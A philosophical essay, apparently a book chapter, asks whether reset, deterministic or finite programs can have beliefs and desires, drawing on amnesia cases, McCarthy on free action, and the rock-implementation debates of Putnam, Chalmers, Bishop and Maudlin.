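The objection conflates how long a program will last with how far ahead it plans. A goal's depth is measured in sub-goals, not minutes, so a goal of depth 1 may take years to achieve and one of depth 50 may take a few seconds. The proof also doesn't require the agent to survive until it reaches its goal. In the lever example, the agent commits itself with its first action. An operator could give it a pair of goals, note which button it pressed, cut the power at once, and then restart it with another pair. Each run would last at most one step, but the operator could still tell from the first actions what the agent had learned about the lever, because it chooses them as the start of a longer plan.

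A thermostat may run for forty years and only ever respond to the present temperature. If we doubt that it really wants the room to be warm, another forty years won't remove the doubt. Likewise, the device that books whatever fare it receives would be just as hard to interpret if it received a fare every minute for a century. The travel program has only one minute left and three possible fares, but it already has a rule for weighing a price now against a better one later.

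## Reset and determinism

Some people see resets as another reason to deny that programs have minds, because a program that keeps restarting from the same point seems to have no past to remember and no plans to pursue. If the program is also deterministic, it can seem no more capable of thought than a music box.

### What a reset removes

Suppose the operator runs the bell program twice. In the first run, the bell rings at step 2, a question comes at step 4, and the program answers yes. The operator resets the program after step 10. In the second run, the bell does not ring, and the program answers no to the same question at step 4. Both answers are correct, because the question is only about the current run.

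The reset erased the mark, so nothing in the second run depends on the first bell. In that run the program doesn't remember the first bell even in the weakest sense. But the mark was there from step 2 to step 10 of the first run, and it produced the answer at step 4. Erasing the mark later doesn't change that, just as you may have remembered on Tuesday what you ate on Monday even if you forgot it by Friday.

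A reset also preserves whatever is in the starting state. Suppose the travel program's starting state includes the goal of getting the customer to Boston. The program books a flight, records the booking and deletes the goal, and then the operator resets it. The record disappears and the goal comes back, so the program will buy a second ticket when it next finds a good fare. The obvious explanation is that it wants her to have a ticket and doesn't know she already has one, so the reset has removed a belief and restored a desire.

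A program's starting state is not a memory of an earlier run. A programmer could start the bell program with the mark already made, and it would answer yes from the first step of every run. No bell made that mark, so it isn't a trace of one, though someone might still call it a false belief. Unlike memories, beliefs and desires don't need to come from the past; a newborn baby wants milk without having learned to.

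The possibility of a reset doesn't by itself prevent a program from remembering. Imagine two computers that run the bell program side by side and receive the same inputs. One has a reset button, which nobody presses. Both programs make their marks at the same step and give the same answers. If only the computer without a button remembered the bell, an engineer could give the other one a memory by removing its button. Likewise, if Nora had a pill in her cupboard that would erase the past day from her mind, she would still remember her breakfast as long as she didn't take the pill.

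### People who can't remember yesterday

A critic may still say that a mind needs memories that outlast a single run. Some people with severe amnesia have almost none. In 1953 a surgeon treated the epilepsy of a man known as H.M. by removing most of his hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to form new memories of events. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* describes Clive Wearing, who kept most of his general knowledge but lost the ability to recall events from his own life after a viral infection effectively destroyed his hippocampus.

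K.C. injured his brain in a motorcycle accident in 1981 and lost nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he could no longer relive any event from his life, including those before the accident. But his intelligence, language and working memory were intact, and he had kept most of his factual knowledge of himself and the world. He was polite and friendly, although he and others said he had once been a thrill-seeker.

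K.C. almost certainly had beliefs. He could follow a conversation and tell people things he had learned at school. The case for desire is less obvious, because these patients lose much of their ability to remember their past and imagine their future. According to *Eliminating episodic memory?*, the psychologist Endel Tulving noted in 1985 that K.C. couldn't imagine events that might happen to him. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* recounts that when someone asked H.M. in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial". One might wonder whether someone who can't imagine the next day can want anything to happen then.

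Psychologists have tested this by offering people a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which is called *delay discounting*. Someone who would take $60 today over $100 in a year discounts more steeply than someone who would wait. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* reports that Donna Kwan and colleagues found that people with amnesia from hippocampal damage made fairly normal decisions of this kind, even though they couldn't imagine future events in detail. One of these experiments had a single patient, K.C., who discounted later rewards about as steeply as healthy volunteers did and chose about as consistently.

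In a later experiment described in the same article, healthy people became more willing to wait for the later reward when researchers prompted them to imagine spending it. Such patients did not, although without the prompt they discounted later rewards at a similar rate to the healthy people. So imagining the future can strengthen a preference about it, but people can have such a preference without imagining it.

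Other evidence points the opposite way. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that among people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease, those who have more trouble remembering and imagining events also discount future rewards more steeply. But memory loss may not be the cause of their impatience. These conditions usually affect much more of the brain than the hippocampus, and *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting* notes that discounting is also especially steep after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. Steep discounting also doesn't show a lack of desire, since a patient who insists on having the money today still wants it.

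Amnesia does prevent people from acquiring some new preferences. In the Iowa Gambling Test, players draw cards from several decks and try to learn which decks pay best. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that patients with hippocampal damage never came to prefer any deck, even with no delay between draws. Their skin still showed signs of arousal before they drew and after they saw the result, so they may well have cared about winning. Similarly, a program that is reset after every draw could start with the goal of winning money, but it could never learn which decks pay best.

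These patients had all lived for years before they lost their memories, and *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* says that amnesic patients perform normally, or nearly so, on several tests of learning without conscious recall. Their cases are therefore evidence against the claim that someone must remember earlier days to have beliefs and desires now, but they don't rule out the weaker claim that a mind must have had a past of some kind. For a program, that past could only be whatever produced its starting state.

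### A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh

A chatbot built on a language model begins each conversation with the same trained network and no record of earlier conversations, unless the company's software saves notes about its users. Like K.C., who had amnesia, it can use language and draw on many general facts, but it can't tell you what you discussed yesterday. This kind of forgetting can't show that a chatbot has no beliefs unless it also shows that K.C. had none.

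A chatbot can reread all of a long conversation as long as the text fits in its context, while a patient like H.M. would forget the beginning within minutes. But H.M. could still improve at some skills with practice, whereas a chatbot's network normally stays fixed while people use it. If Hoel is right that consciousness requires continual learning, H.M. could meet that requirement even though the chatbot does not.

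K.C. also learned his facts by living among the things they were about, such as the streets whose names he knew. A language model gets most of its general knowledge from text during training. It never remembered that training as a series of episodes, whereas K.C. once had such memories of his past and lost them. A company can also run thousands of copies of one model at once, each in a separate conversation, so it isn't clear what would correspond to the single person who wakes up each morning with no memory of the day before. Someone could cite these differences to argue that chatbots lack beliefs, but the argument would then rest on how chatbots learn or how many of them there are, not on the fact that each conversation starts fresh.

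### Runs that repeat exactly

Together, reset and determinism make runs repeatable. If the operator resets the bell program and gives it the same 10 inputs, it will pass through the same states and give the same answers. If the operator changes one input, any difference in the run must come from that change.

An observer who can reset or copy a deterministic program can easily write its table by experiment. There are 3^10, or 59,049, runs of 10 steps, and each run also provides the answers for the shorter histories it begins with. At one step per second, she could work through every run in just under a week. If she couldn't reset or copy the program, she would see only one run, and so only 10 of the 88,572 possible histories. If the program tossed coins, she would have to repeat each run many times to estimate the probabilities. Moore's theorem also limits what she could learn about the program's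 workings from the finished table.

But repeating runs only helps the observer discover the table. The correct answer for each history would be the same even if nobody could reset the program. Nobody can tabulate Nora's behaviour this way, because nobody can return her to her state at eight o'clock this morning.

Suppose someone could return a woman to the state she was in at the start of a morning, along with everything around her. She would walk to the kitchen and put the kettle on each time the morning restarted. After a few repetitions, an observer would know exactly when she would reach for the tea. It would be odd to conclude from this that she didn't want tea, since wanting it is why she reaches for it.

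How predictable a machine is also depends on who is predicting it. In a paper on free will in robots, McCarthy (2000) imagines three ways to predict a chess program. Superhuman Martians could work out its move from the state of its electronics. A person with less computing power could run the same program on another machine. An ordinary chess player might rule out the disastrous moves but be unable to tell which of two others the program will choose. If predictability ruled out beliefs, whether the program had any would depend on which of these observers was predicting it.

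### McCarthy on free action

McCarthy thought that a deterministic machine could act deliberately as well as have beliefs. In his 1979 paper on ascribing mental qualities, he suggested that an output is a deliberate action, rather than something that merely happens to the machine, if the output would have been different had the machine's intentions been different.

To apply this test, we need to know what would have happened if one thing had changed. McCarthy held that claims of this kind get their meaning from a theory that treats the situation as having separate parts. Suppose that in some theory a quantity u depends on x, y and z, and that u is 3 when all three are 1, and 5 when x is 2 and the others are 1. If all three are in fact 1, then within this theory u would be 5 if x were 2, because we change x and leave the rest alone. People routinely settle such questions by sharing a theory,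 even though someone might object that in the real world a change in x would also change y. McCarthy describes two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One says he should have bent his knees, and the other that he should have put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first was right, without having to imagine a whole alternative world.

He defined free action in a similar way, relative to a theory that ascribes to a machine both beliefs and a tendency to do what it believes will advance its goals. In this theory, a belief such as "I should do this now" sets off an action. The action was free if changing that belief to "I shouldn't do this now" would have prevented it.

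The travel program can pass this test. With two fares left, it sees a price of $180, compares it with the $200 that waiting would cost on average, concludes that it should book, and books. If we changed its conclusion and left everything else alone, it would decline the fare. If an engineer had instead wired the computer to send a booking request whatever the program concluded, changing the conclusion would make no difference, so the booking would not be free. Both versions are deterministic, and someone with a complete description could predict either booking. They differ in whether the program's belief about what it should do controls whether it books.

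The bell program is too simple for the test. The theory that fits it best ascribes only beliefs about the bell, and no separate belief about what the program should say. But McCarthy wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time where possible, so a program could have a belief without being able to act freely.

In his 2000 paper, McCarthy also gave a meaning to "it can, but it won't" for machines that are, as he put it, as deterministic as you can get. In a simplified version of his example, one automaton sends numbers to another, which starts at 0 and adds up what it receives. The first automaton's rules make it send a 2 at the start, so the total goes to 2 and never equals 1. To find out what the first automaton *can* do, McCarthy disconnects its output and supposes that we choose the signals. If we sent a 1, the total would be 1, so the first automaton can bring the total to 1, but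 it won't. A third automaton that could only add to the total can't do this, because the first one's 2 has already taken the total past 1.

On this definition, what something can do depends on where we cut it off from the world. If we cut a person off at the joints, we have to say that he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would carry him over it. If we cut at the nerves that lead to his muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. McCarthy thought that several of these notions were useful and that none was the single best. He warned against narrowing them until a person can do only what he actually does, because the word "can" would then be superfluous.

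In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002) traces the feeling of freedom to how a deterministic mechanism chooses. The mechanism first lists the available actions, using a theory in which any of them might happen, and then picks the one whose consequences seem best. While the travel program compares booking with declining, it has to treat both as open because it hasn't yet worked out which it will do.

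### The incompatibilist's objection

Incompatibilists deny that this is freedom, because they hold that nobody acts freely if earlier events and the laws of nature allow only one outcome. Peter van Inwagen argued in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that, if determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither is up to us, so our actions aren't either. The same argument applies to the travel program, which didn't choose its rules, its starting state or the fares. In McCarthy's test, we consider what would have happened if the program had reached a different conclusion, but given its past, it couldn't have reached one.

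McCarthy would reply that he is describing another kind of freedom, one that people care about a great deal. He points out that East Germany denied its citizens choices, not the freedom that some hope to find in quantum mechanics. He also sets aside the question of when someone deserves praise or blame, which is where the incompatibilist's argument matters most.

Whoever is right, the dispute is about free will, not belief or desire. Van Inwagen doesn't deny that people have wants. He argues that if Nora wants tea and goes to make some, neither the wanting nor the making was up to her. Most of our beliefs aren't up to us anyway, and neither is thirst. When you see a red shirt in good light, you can't decide to believe that it is green, but nobody doubts that you believe it is red.

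A deterministic system can be sensitive to reasons. The bell program outputs "yes" because the bell has rung, and would have output "no" if it hadn't. This counts against the argument, made by some philosophers, that a determined belief can't be rational because its holder would have believed it whatever the reasons for it.

### Adding random numbers

Adding randomness to a deterministic program seems to make no difference to whether it has beliefs, just as McCarthy agrees with those who say that randomness makes no difference to free will. Suppose the bell program tosses a coin before each answer and ignores its mark whenever the coin lands heads. Its answers are now harder to predict, but only because they depend less on whether the bell has rung, so we would have less reason to say that they express a belief.

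Randomness doesn't even remove the finite list of histories. We can treat each coin toss as part of the input. With one toss at every step, the program has six possible inputs instead of three, and the number of histories rises from 88,572 to

6 + 6^2 + ... + 6^10 = 72,559,410.

Most programs don't use real chance. They calculate random-looking numbers from a starting number called a seed. If the seed is part of the starting state, a reset restores it, and the program makes the same "random" choices in every run with the same inputs.

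### Mapping a run onto a rock

We have relied so far on what the program would have done in other possible runs, such as what it would have answered if the bell had rung, or what it would have booked if it had concluded something else. But each run follows only one path. If only the series of states that a program actually passes through matters, there is a stronger argument against computational accounts of the mind than any based on reset.

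In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical object exposed to its surroundings implements every finite automaton. A physical system *implements* an automaton if it carries out the automaton's rules. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof before criticising it. The proof can be illustrated with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Signals such as light and gravity keep reaching the rock from its changing surroundings, so Putnam assumed that it is never in exactly the same total state twice. To show that the rock implements an automaton that alternates between states A and B, he would divide the seven minutes into one-minute stages. A then stands for all the states the rock is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B for all its states during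 the other three. Under this labelling, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton would.

Mark Bishop, a computer scientist in London, uses a similar method to argue against the idea that running a program could produce conscious experience. In *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (2020), he considers a three-state machine that Turing described in 1950. At each tick of a clock, its arm moves from 12 o'clock to 4, from 4 to 8, or from 8 back to 12, unless a brake holds it in place. Bishop imitates the machine with a counter, like a car's odometer, that goes up by one at each tick. We only have to decide which arm position each reading stands for.

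| Counter reading | Arm position if the brake stays off | Arm position if the brake is on for the first tick only |
|---|---|---|
| 000000 | 12 | 12 |
| 000001 | 4 | 12 |
| 000002 | 8 | 4 |
| 000003 | 12 | 8 |
| 000004 | 4 | 12 |
| 000005 | 8 | 4 |

The number of possible paths for a machine with a brake grows rapidly, and Bishop accepts that a counter can't easily follow them all. But if we know in advance when the brake will be on, only one path is left, and we can match its states to the counter's readings one by one. We could do the same for a robot after someone had recorded all its sensor input. A rock would work as well as a counter, since we need only a series of states that never repeats.

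Bishop (2002) had already defended this limited version of Putnam's claim in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. The claim is only that, over a finite period, any open physical system goes through the states that a given program goes through on a given input. Bishop thinks this is enough to show that if a robot were conscious because its program went through certain states, every rock would be conscious too. He finds that absurd, so he concludes that no machine is conscious merely because of the program it runs.

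We can treat the bell program the same way. Suppose its inputs are nothing, bell, nothing, question. It has no mark after the first step and has one after each of the other three. We could let a rock's first minute stand for "no mark" and its next three minutes for "mark". If going through these states were enough for believing that the bell has rung, the rock would believe it. With different labels, it would believe something else during the same four minutes.

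### What would have happened with other inputs

Chalmers replies that a system implements a program only if, from any of the program's states and under any input, including inputs that never arrive, it would go into the next state that the program's rules specify. The rock and the counter go through the right states for one run of the program, but that isn't enough, because they don't match the rules that produced the run.

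Suppose we label the counter's readings for a brake that stays off, so that 000002 stands for 8 o'clock and 000003 stands for 12. If somebody puts the brake on when the counter reads 000002, Turing's arm stays at 8, but the counter still moves on to 000003. We can't fix this by changing the label, because 000003 would have to stand for 8 if the brake is on and 12 if it is off.

Another problem with Putnam's example is that the rock went through its seven stages only because of everything that happened to it in those seven minutes. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that Putnam hadn't labeled. Chalmers notes that an object containing a reliable clock avoids this problem. If the object also contains a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, other dial positions can stand for the states that the run never reached. He proves that any object with both a clock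 and a dial of this kind implements every automaton *without* inputs. He doesn't think this threatens computational theories of the mind, because automata without inputs are trivial. Each can only follow a fixed path that ends in a loop.

Chalmers thinks that a mind must be able to work in more than one way. He considers someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed, and so might seem to have no inputs. She still has a mind, and he points out that her brain would respond in complicated ways if something stimulated the areas that normally deal with sight.

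Chalmers goes on to show that adding inputs doesn't solve everything. Suppose a device keeps a complete record of its inputs and gives the right outputs. Each possible record leads to exactly one state of the program we want to find in the device, so we can label the record with that state. If the device also has a dial to cover any states that no record reaches, it will make every required transition, including those for inputs that never come. In this way, a device that records its inputs and always outputs zero implements an automaton that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs zero whatever the result. Chalmers finds this very counterintuitive.

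The bell program's table machine is a device of this kind, because its place in the table records the whole history. We can label the 28,501 places after a bell "mark" and the others "no mark", and every transition will be correct until the table runs out. Chalmers asks whether this matters. A finite table has no transitions at its outer edge, so one could say that it doesn't fully implement the automaton, but he then asks whether the same could be said of a human being with a finite lifetime.

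Chalmers's solution is to treat the state of a brain or a computer as many components, each of which changes in response to some of the others. He requires a separate region of the physical system for every component, and the right transitions for every combination of component values. A simple record of inputs fails because it has no separate regions that change in this way. A system could still meet these requirements if each region recorded everything in all the regions, but a system with three components would then triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. Chalmers would like to exclude even these impossibly large systems, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

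This requirement would separate the travel program from its table, because the travel program stores its goal and the number of fares left in different places. It wouldn't separate the bell program from its table. A single mark has only one component, so the table machine still implements the bell program on Chalmers's definition. Someone who wants to say that only the bell program believes the bell has rung must appeal to the uniform mechanism, or to one of the earlier reasons for thinking the group of 28,501 places is artificial.

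### Machinery that nobody uses

Chalmers's reply depends on transitions that don't take place. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already questioned whether such transitions could matter to experience. He argues that what you feel at a given moment depends only on what your brain is doing at that moment. If you had a toothache, an object placed next to your head that had no physical effect on you couldn't change the pain.

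Maudlin then imagines a machine called Olympia, which consists largely of water tanks and a moving hose. *Conscious Computations* explains that it computes by filling empty tanks and draining full ones. Its builders arrange the tanks in advance so that it reproduces one particular run of a program that supposedly produces a conscious experience. On its own, Olympia only replays that run. It would do the wrong thing if the input were different, so someone like Chalmers would say that it isn't running the program.

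The builders now add spare machinery that would take over if the input were different. With it attached, Olympia has all the right transitions, so she is running the program. But the input isn't different, so the spare machinery never moves. *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind* raises the question of whether connecting this machinery makes Olympia conscious and disconnecting it takes her experience away, even though the water flows in exactly the same way. Maudlin thinks the connection can't make that difference. He concludes that we can't hold both that experience depends only on present physical activity and that it depends on running the right program.

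Maudlin's argument is distinct from Putnam's. *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* points out that Maudlin assumes that requiring the right transitions does stop rocks from implementing everything. He objects that the requirement makes consciousness depend on the wrong thing.

Bishop uses a similar idea against Chalmers. He imagines a robot that runs a whole program on a known input, and deletes, one at a time, the transitions that the input won't use. The robot's behaviour and actual states stay the same throughout, but by the end it can only repeat one run. If it was conscious at the start and isn't at the end, its experience must have changed because of deletions that didn't affect anything it did. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006) presents Bishop's argument as a dilemma. If computing only means going through the right states,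 then what a system computes depends too much on how an observer labels those states for computation to explain consciousness. If computing means having the right causal transitions, then transitions the robot never uses must affect whether it is conscious.

Defenders of computational theories have criticized Olympia. Hardcastle argues in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for working something out with the actual computations. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that the input must be an active cause of what a computer does, which Olympia's input is not, because her builders have already arranged for everything to happen. Chalmers says only that Maudlin's argument needs a full treatment of its own.

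Even if Maudlin and Bishop are right about experience, their argument is hard to apply to belief. Maudlin's premise is plausible because a pain exists entirely while someone feels it. Beliefs are different, since Nora believes that Paris is in France even while she is fast asleep. This is true partly because of what she would say or do if the question came up. Maudlin himself allows that the content of a thought may depend on more than what the brain is doing. He says that an exact copy of his brain that had only just come into existence might be unable to think about the fact that ice is made of water, although it would have the same experiences.

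What a system would have done in other circumstances matters for belief, and for desire understood as a disposition to act. When the temperature is 20 degrees, a working thermometer and one stuck at 20 give the same reading, but only the working one measures the temperature, because only it would have shown 25 if the day had been warmer. Similarly, suppose an engineer deletes the bell program's rule for making a mark, in a run where the bell happens to stay silent. The program goes through the same states and still answers no to every question. But it would now answer no whatever the bell did, so we can no longer learn anything about the bell from its answer. Someone who thinks that remembering or wanting always involves a feeling would still have to answer Maudlin's argument.

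### One actual history or finitely many possible ones

The trouble with rocks comes from looking at only one possible history, not from having finitely many. A program that accepted infinitely many different inputs would still receive just one sequence of them, and we could match the states of that run to the readings of a large enough counter. Chalmers notes that with a clock that never repeats its states, the matching could continue forever.

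The trick is harder when we consider all of a finite program's possible histories. The bell program has to give the right answers in all 88,572 of them, while a rock fails on the second, because ringing a bell beside it doesn't move it from "no mark" to "mark". The table machine does respond to every input that can reach it in 10 steps, so doubts about it have to be about how it is organised inside.
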